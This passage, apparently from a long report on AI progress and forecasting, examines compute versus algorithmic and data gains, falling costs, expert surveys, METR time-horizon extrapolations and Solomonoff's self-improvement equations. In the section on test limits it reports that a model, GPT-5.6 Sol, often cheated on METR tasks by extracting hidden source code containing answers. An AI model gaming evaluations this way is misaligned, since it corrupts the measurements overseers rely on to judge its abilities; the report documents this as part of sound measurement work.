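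The weak point of the 352-fold figure is that it relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the LSTMs in these experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. A small error in the slope of the trend line would change the figure a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are.

### Data

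Most of these estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress, since a model that learns from better text needs less compute. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from better data, and that between 2022 and 2024 developers mostly just scaled up their models and data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. The 2019 text consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text came from a crawl of the whole web, which a program had filtered for text likely to improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes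 reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han report a yearly rate of 1.57-fold for using the newest recipe and the newest data together, which comes to about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate factors for recipe and data would give 44-fold, so their effects overlap, as those of the components did in the other experiment.

The "mostly data" and "mostly Transformers" results are compatible. Patel and Han start in 2019, when everyone had already switched to Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that later design changes saved little compute. Patel and Han still think work on models mattered, mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable at all. Big training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't, so experiments with small models can't measure that contribution. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have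 room to learn from mediocre text.

It isn't obvious whether better data counts as an idea or an investment. Working out how to filter a web crawl is an idea. But according to Ho, leading developers also spend billions of dollars a year on data, and they use large models to write training text for smaller ones, which turns compute into data. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so this kind of efficiency depends on a large model having been trained first.

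### How much of the time horizon is due to compute

Whitfill and colleagues went further than the others and traced the growth in time horizons almost entirely to compute. Their model has two steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. A 1% increase in either training compute or algorithmic efficiency raises the time horizon by about 0.45%.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

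If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute would make the time horizon grow half as fast.

The first step is based on measurements, but the second is an assumption. The model includes experiments but not researchers, so it can't show that algorithms improved because of compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this is contestable. When they added researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without researchers, but they took their estimate of how much researchers matter from other work on OpenAI.

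Their data also allow a split between compute and algorithms without the second step. Algorithmic efficiency must have risen about 3.5-fold a year to explain how fast time horizons grew. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 4.1-fold annual increase in the training compute of notable models. At these rates, training compute accounts for slightly more than half of the growth. But the 95% confidence interval for algorithms is about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so compute's share could range from a little over a quarter to two-thirds.

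Other estimates don't narrow this down much. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, produced the 44-fold figure for image recognition that Cotra relied on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates.

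| Source | What needed less compute | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching a 2012 image-recognition program | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text equally well | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at large budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Reaching a given score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
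| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Reaching a given time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5× |

The differences look small but compound quickly. Over ten years, 1.6-fold a year gives about 110-fold, and 3.5-fold a year gives about 280,000-fold.

All these figures may also understate what ideas contributed. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that researchers can measure a gain in efficiency only after someone has managed the task at least once. When no earlier method could have produced an ability with any realistic amount of compute, the gain is enormous, but the statistics leave it out.

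### The falling price of a given result

Another way to measure progress is by the cost of a finished model's answers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of a longer report for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

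Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the fall would reflect shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. One reader of the summary objected that investors are also covering the companies' losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. To exclude the effects of competition, the study also looked only at models that anybody can download and run. After removing the falling price of hardware as well, it attributed about 3-fold a year to algorithms.

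*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that this 3-fold figure is similar to the figures for training only by coincidence. It attributes most of the savings in running models to training small models on the output of ever better large ones. Repeating last year's result keeps getting cheaper, but the hardware argument is about getting a result for the first time, which keeps getting more expensive, as the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs shows.

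### Which came first

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives one reading of this history: "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress." On this reading, the ideas that worked could be tested only with abundant hardware. The Transformer is the best example. At 10^15 FLOP, near the bottom of the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, all the improvements together gave about an 8-fold gain. A computer running at Moravec's 1 MIPS would have needed more than 30 years for one training run of that size, so a researcher who thought of the Transformer in 1985 could not have found out whether it was any good. A gaming card from around 2012, at roughly 10^12 operations a second, could do the same run in under 20 minutes.

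The other reading is that money followed ideas that had already begun to work. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto started the boom with AlexNet, an image-recognition program they trained in about a week on two gaming cards. Google bought their company the next year. In 2017, the Google researchers who introduced the Transformer trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Both training runs were inexpensive even by academic standards. The large sums came later. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

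Both readings fit the record if one separates hardware from money, which the original claim lumped together. AlexNet's hardware was cheap because video game players had paid for its development. AI researchers got the computing power before the funding, and the early breakthroughs needed only the computing power. So the record supports Moravec fairly well on hardware, and it counts against the idea that a lack of funding was mainly what held AI back. After about 2020, hardware and money are harder to separate, because each new result required a budget that only an earlier result could justify.

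Results from the same years also count against the most extreme positions. Models improved enormously although nobody has worked out how people create explanations. David Deutsch had thought faster computers wouldn't help until somebody did. But the same hardware would have produced much worse results with the methods of 2012. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the new algorithms were equivalent to a 3,360-fold increase in compute, or five to six years of growth at recent rates. Without those algorithms, that growth would probably have taken longer, because investors would have had less to get excited about.

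The most recent progress fits the compute-first reading less well. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the best explanation. In September 2024, OpenAI also released the first models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Reasoning at length was a new idea, but it uses a lot of extra compute each time the model runs.

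### What a fair test would need

The problem with this evidence is that all the inputs grew together. While compute grew severalfold a year, OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, and the quantity of data and the number of people trying out ideas also grew. Whitfill and colleagues observe that the same investment pays for both the staff and the machines. Statistics on published models cannot isolate the effect of one input if it never changed without the others.

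A better test would compare developers whose hardware changed for reasons unrelated to their results. Microsoft, for example, cut $5 billion from its planned spending for 2026 because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. If a delay like that left some research teams short of compute while their staff and budgets stayed the same, their progress over the next year would show how much the compute had mattered. Only the companies could make that comparison. Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to publish how fast their algorithms improve internally and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also says the rate of efficiency progress is the number most worth measuring better, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

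Researchers could run one useful experiment without the companies. The modern version of Stockfish on a 1994 computer showed what new software could do with old hardware. To test old software on new hardware, they could train an LSTM with the methods of 2012 on a budget of 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which fifty RTX 5090 cards, costing $100,000 at list price, could perform in about a month at full speed. An LSTM would use the cards inefficiently because it has to process each text in order, and researchers would need many trial runs to tune it fairly. The true cost might be ten or a hundred times higher, which is still very little compared with what the industry spends in a day.

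## What forecasters expect now and why they disagree

Moravec had little to extrapolate except the price of computing. Forecasters today can also survey thousands of researchers, compare AI systems with skilled people on timed tasks, and read internal figures from AI companies. Their forecasts for human-level AI still range from the late 2020s to the next century.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, Grace's forecasting project, has run the largest surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it asked people who had published at leading AI conferences to make forecasts assuming that science continues without major disruption. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecasts for each question reach a 50% chance.

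| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates for machines doing every task and every occupation should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks. In the 2023 survey, they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues, who published the survey as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), didn't know why. The order of the questions may have contributed. People who got the occupation question had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think harder about difficult cases. Whatever the reason, such a large gap between answers to similar questions suggests that few respondents had a firm view.

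The forecast date for AI that can do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

AI researchers have also been poor at predicting progress in fields close to their own. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to start routinely producing theorems fit for top mathematics journals around 2060, and thought automating AI research would take more than eighty years. AI was solving famous open problems by 2026, and it already does a growing share of AI research.

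### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

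People often quote 2050 as if it were the year with a 50% chance, but it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same assumption, so their overall chance passes 50% somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact view of any one panelist.)

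The panel's near-term forecasts already look too low. Panelists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When they made their predictions, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters were about 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

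Metaculus, a website where anybody can post forecasts and build a track record, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions. In 2020 the site's forecasters put this about fifty years away, but by late 2024 their median forecast was around 2031. The question is hard to interpret because an AI that could run a laboratory might fail the car test for lack of good robot hands, and one that passed all four tests might still be unable to manage a month-long project.

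The general public expects slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The experts follow the field closely, but people who choose to work on AI may also be more optimistic about it to begin with. That optimism can't fully explain the gap, because the superforecasters, whom the institute values for their forecasting record, gave the earliest date.

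### Extrapolating the time horizon

Many of the earliest dates rest on METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

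*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours in February 2026.

METR (2026) found a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025 with its original tasks, and growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, though its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of four to seven months.

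A month of work is 168 hours, counting 21 days of eight hours. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If it was exactly 16 hours, it has to grow 10.5-fold to reach a month, which is about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.5). That would take about 14 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

The same model's 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours. The two figures imply that *k* is about 0.84, and the curve then gives a 99% time horizon of four minutes.

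| Success rate | Time horizon, May 2026 | Doublings needed | One month of work, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 11.2 | Early 2030 | Late 2032 |

The last row is the least certain, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure such high success rates. It assumes *k* stays the same. METR expects high-reliability time horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate.

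Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is an arbitrary and very low bar, and that reliability is the main weakness of current AI. The figure of four minutes at 99% supports his point about current AI. But if the trend continues, requiring 99% delays the result by only two and a half to four and a half years, just as a thousandfold error about the brain delayed Moravec's date by only a decade or so. Marcus's objection supports a date in the 2040s only when combined with an argument that the trend will slow down a lot.

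The panel's experts seem to expect progress to slow. They predict that the 80% time horizon will reach eight hours in 2030, but growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which at recent rates would be complete between late 2026 and early 2027.

### What the tests leave out

METR's tests can barely measure the best models any more. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) put its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to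 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

A program can score METR's tasks, and they seldom require working with other people or making good use of a limited resource. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks that because of these faults and a small, biased sample of human testers, the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges much of this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

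Figures from inside the AI companies now give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On OpenAI's own work, the 50% time horizon was probably under three hours in October, far below the estimate from METR's tasks months earlier for a comparable model. Starting from three hours, the horizon would need 5.8 doublings to reach a month of work, which it would do between autumn 2028 and spring 2030.

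Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a much larger gap at 80% success. After he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, OpenAI's agents reached 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

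A constant 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, or about two to three years. A growing gap would be far more damaging to the forecasts, but OpenAI's table doesn't clearly show one. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-term trend. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, a possibility OpenAI raised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

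### The AI Futures Project's model

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that automates its own development becomes superintelligent within a few years. The project's forecasting model centres on a milestone called Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

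The model originally relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. So the AI Futures Project later added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in spring 2028.

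Present uplift is the least reliable of Kokotajlo's three numbers. His lower bound was 1.04, from a METR experiment that probably underestimated it because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in an internal survey. If his other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 4 moves the date to summer 2027, and 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. The range is fairly narrow for such different starting points only because the method assumes a steady five-month doubling throughout.

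All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he saw as some reason to be more confident. But he had chosen the numbers for all of them, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards what they already believed. Their comparison of *AI 2027* with events is a better check, and it found that events had moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted speed by mid-2026. Thomas Kwa at METR built a simpler model with eight parameters, which predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

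### What AI can do in December 2026

AI is now better at mathematics than most experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In September, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

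AI is much less dependable in the everyday work of a research organisation. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said the agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop", which people had to check closely before using it on a larger scale.

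These results are compatible because failed attempts matter less in proving theorems than in writing research reports. Ninety-nine failed attempts at a theorem do little harm if the hundredth is a proof, since experts or a proof-checking program can pick it out. Writing a report involves deciding what to ask, noticing that a figure looks wrong and choosing what deserves a reader's attention, and no program can check those decisions. A research organisation can't publish a hundred reports and hope that one is right, so extra attempts don't help much if AI can't tell its good reports from its bad ones.

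Whether AI is already "human-level" depends on the definition:

- Solomonoff's machine needed problem-solving ability near a human's in the fields people designed it for. In mathematics, AI has clearly reached this.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. AI research is one of them, and OpenAI's agents still fail at too many research tasks for AI to have met the definition.
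- Muehlhauser's 95% of occupations and AI Impacts' "every task" both include a great deal of manual work, so they are further away still.

Cost probably isn't stopping AI from meeting the institute's definition. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, and the agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per day for each researcher. An eight-hour day of agent time therefore cost roughly $400, which is less than a skilled person's daily pay, though much of the work needs checking.

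### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could agree with him about everything the model can do. The AI Futures Project's early dates refer mainly to programming, and it separately forecasts when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

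Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if development goes as fast as technology allows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what will happen, including any delays that governments or companies impose. Such delays are no longer a remote possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this year for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a slowdown happens, 2050 could be a good forecast even if the AI Futures Project is right about the technology.

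Whether a forecast includes physical work explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. The panel's definition excludes physical work, yet its date is later than AI Impacts' 2047, which covers every task. Physical work matters more for the question about occupations and for the Metaculus question, which includes assembling a model car.

Much more of the disagreement is about whether the trend on tidy software tasks will extend to other work. If time horizons in some occupation are a thousand times shorter than in software but double equally fast, that occupation is only ten doublings behind, and its 50% time horizon reaches a month between late 2030 and early 2034. People who expect AGI around 2050 must think either that progress elsewhere is slower or that a long time horizon is a poor measure of what jobs require. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because on tasks that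 took people around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it always fails have something in common, such as a need for good judgement, longer time horizons may not help with them.

Research judgement matters most, because an AI that could choose good experiments would speed up everything else. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They are also weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, according to TechRadar. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra's initial training. Two months later, some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but had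 worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer.

METR has tried to measure AI research ability in dollars. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The best two models gained about 1 and 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly $2,500 for each percentage point, so the agents were cheaper only for small gains, up to about $3,300 of spending. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original. The test was hard because volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and newer models may do better.

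The last big disagreement is about whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

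But outsiders can't check the 80%. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. The index also covers only easily measured work, where AI does best. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the speed-up, but left open how much came from AI. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four public measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which would also explain part of what METR saw.

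The forecast dates depend more on what is causing the acceleration than on most arguments about definitions. If AI is causing most of it, better models will speed up the work on their successors, and a forecast based on the seven-month doubling of 2019 to 2025 will give dates that are too late. If growing budgets are causing it, progress will slow when the companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly.

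## Self-improvement when hardware is the only limit

METR is trying to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research. In 1985, Solomonoff worked out where such a speed-up would lead if an artificial researcher's contribution depended only on its hardware. His version of the intelligence explosion relies on the price of the machines, rather than on their skill at designing better machines, as Good's did.

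### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff divided progress in AI into seven milestones. Milestone A was the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, and the other six were still to come.

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
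| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person, in the fields people designed it for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine about as capable as the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine many times as capable as that community | About 11 years after the hardware for F costs $100 million |

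If "a few years" means ten, adding up the shortest of these gaps puts Milestone E in 2001 and Milestone G in 2022, while adding up the longest puts them in 2055 and 2076. With the narrower range for Milestone B, the latest date for G is 2051.

The milestones haven't arrived in Solomonoff's order. AI has reached Milestone E in mathematics, although nobody has a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff thought people might build something "superficially like" Milestone E without the theory, but he had in mind a large collection of expert systems on a very fast computer, and doubted it would go far. Milestone C looked distant in 1985. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had failed to improve its own methods. Doug Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but couldn't find good rules of thumb for its own use.

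He made a separate estimate of the timing from hardware prices. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. At most several thousand people were responsible for the advances in computer science, so 10,000 such machines would roughly match them, at a cost of $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million for all the machines, or $10,000 each. The final stage would then begin around 2025. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a $2,000 graphics card now has the necessary arithmetic speed, so the forecast of $10,000 per machine was, if anything, too high.

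### Buying researchers

Solomonoff modelled the final stage with two equations:

*dc/dt = R x*

*d(ln x)/dt = A c*

Here *t* is the time in years, and *d/dt* means the rate of change per year. The other symbols are:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. It starts at 1, when all its members are human, and the number of people stays constant.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
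- *R* is the amount spent on artificial researchers each year. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many of them as there are human researchers.
- *A* determines how fast the existing community improves computers. Solomonoff wanted computing power per dollar to double every four years when *c* is 1, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733.

The first equation turns money into researchers, and it turns the same money into more of them as computers get cheaper. The second makes computers improve faster as the community grows. When the machines have doubled the community, computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead of four. Combining the two equations gives:

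*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*

The *c²* causes the explosion, because a community twice as large eventually grows about four times as fast.

With Solomonoff's example of $10 million a year, *R* is 0.1. The table shows the size of the community under his equations and under two simpler assumptions about the price of computing.

| Year | Price never falls | Price halves every four years regardless | AI researchers speed up the fall |
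|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 11.6 |
| 11 | 2.1 | 4.3 | Infinite |

For the first four years, the feedback makes almost no difference. The machines match the human researchers after 5.3 years, and the community reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years. It reaches a hundred times its original size six weeks before it becomes infinite.

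Solomonoff gave the time to infinity for three levels of spending. Integrating his equation gives times about 0.1 year shorter in each case, so he probably made a small numerical error. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeats it.

| *R* | Spending a year | Solomonoff's figure | Integrating the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
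| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

A hundredfold difference in spending changes the date by only 17 years, so anyone who accepts the equations can estimate the date without knowing the budget very precisely.

### What to make of the infinity

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one appears in science, it usually means the equations stop being valid before that point. He thought the weak assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors and then integrated circuits. He could see new technologies that would allow several more factors of ten, but for anything after those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

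Solomonoff still thought that hundredfold growth of the community, his Milestone G, was very likely within the 11 years. That growth requires computing power per dollar to rise about 8,700-fold after 2025, on top of the thousandfold rise before it, and to double every two weeks by the end. Milestone G therefore falls in the part of the curve that he had least reason to trust. Tenfold growth is easier to believe because it needs only an 87-fold improvement, and computing power per dollar is still taking about five months to double when the community reaches that size.

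If the price of computing keeps halving every four years, the community grows a hundredfold in about 30 years even without feedback. Feedback mainly affects how long this takes, and could shorten it to about a decade.

The equations also assume that anyone can buy any amount of hardware immediately. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend at least $720 billion this year. If they spent it all on artificial researchers at Solomonoff's price of $10,000 each, *R* would be about 7,200 and the community would become infinite in 23 days, though no chip industry could supply that much hardware.

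Moravec studied how strong the feedback has to be to produce an infinity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Some advances do multiply each other's benefits, such as a better sorting method and a better circuit. But he called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how many still led to infinity.

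Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the question to one equation, *dx/dt = x^p*. If *p* is 1, *x* grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If *p* is above 1, *x* becomes infinite in finite time: at time 1 if *p* is 2, at time 10 if *p* is 1.1, and at time 100 if *p* is 1.01.

It would be very hard to tell from data which kind of growth is happening. By time 10, the curves for *p* = 1 and *p* = 1.01 have both risen more than 20,000-fold, and they differ by a factor of less than two. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) concludes more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will go to infinity. Sandberg thinks models that go to infinity can still be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and they only mark where the theory stops applying.

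### The same mind on faster chips

Solomonoff's machines become more numerous, but a machine can also become faster. Bostrom pointed out that an AI would think twice as fast if its hardware speed doubled, even if nobody improved its software and it learned nothing new. After a few doublings it would be what he called a "weak superintelligence", with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. At his rate of one doubling every 18 months, an AI that started at human speed would think a thousand times as fast after 15 years.

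Yudkowsky made this much more dramatic in 1996 by having the AIs design the chips. His version, which Hutter (2012) quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, goes as follows:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research.
2. Once AIs as capable as people do it, speed doubles after every two years of *their* work.
3. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast and get through two years of work in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three.

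The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. Ord attributes a version of this series to Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's own model has a four-year doubling time and depends on how much people spend.

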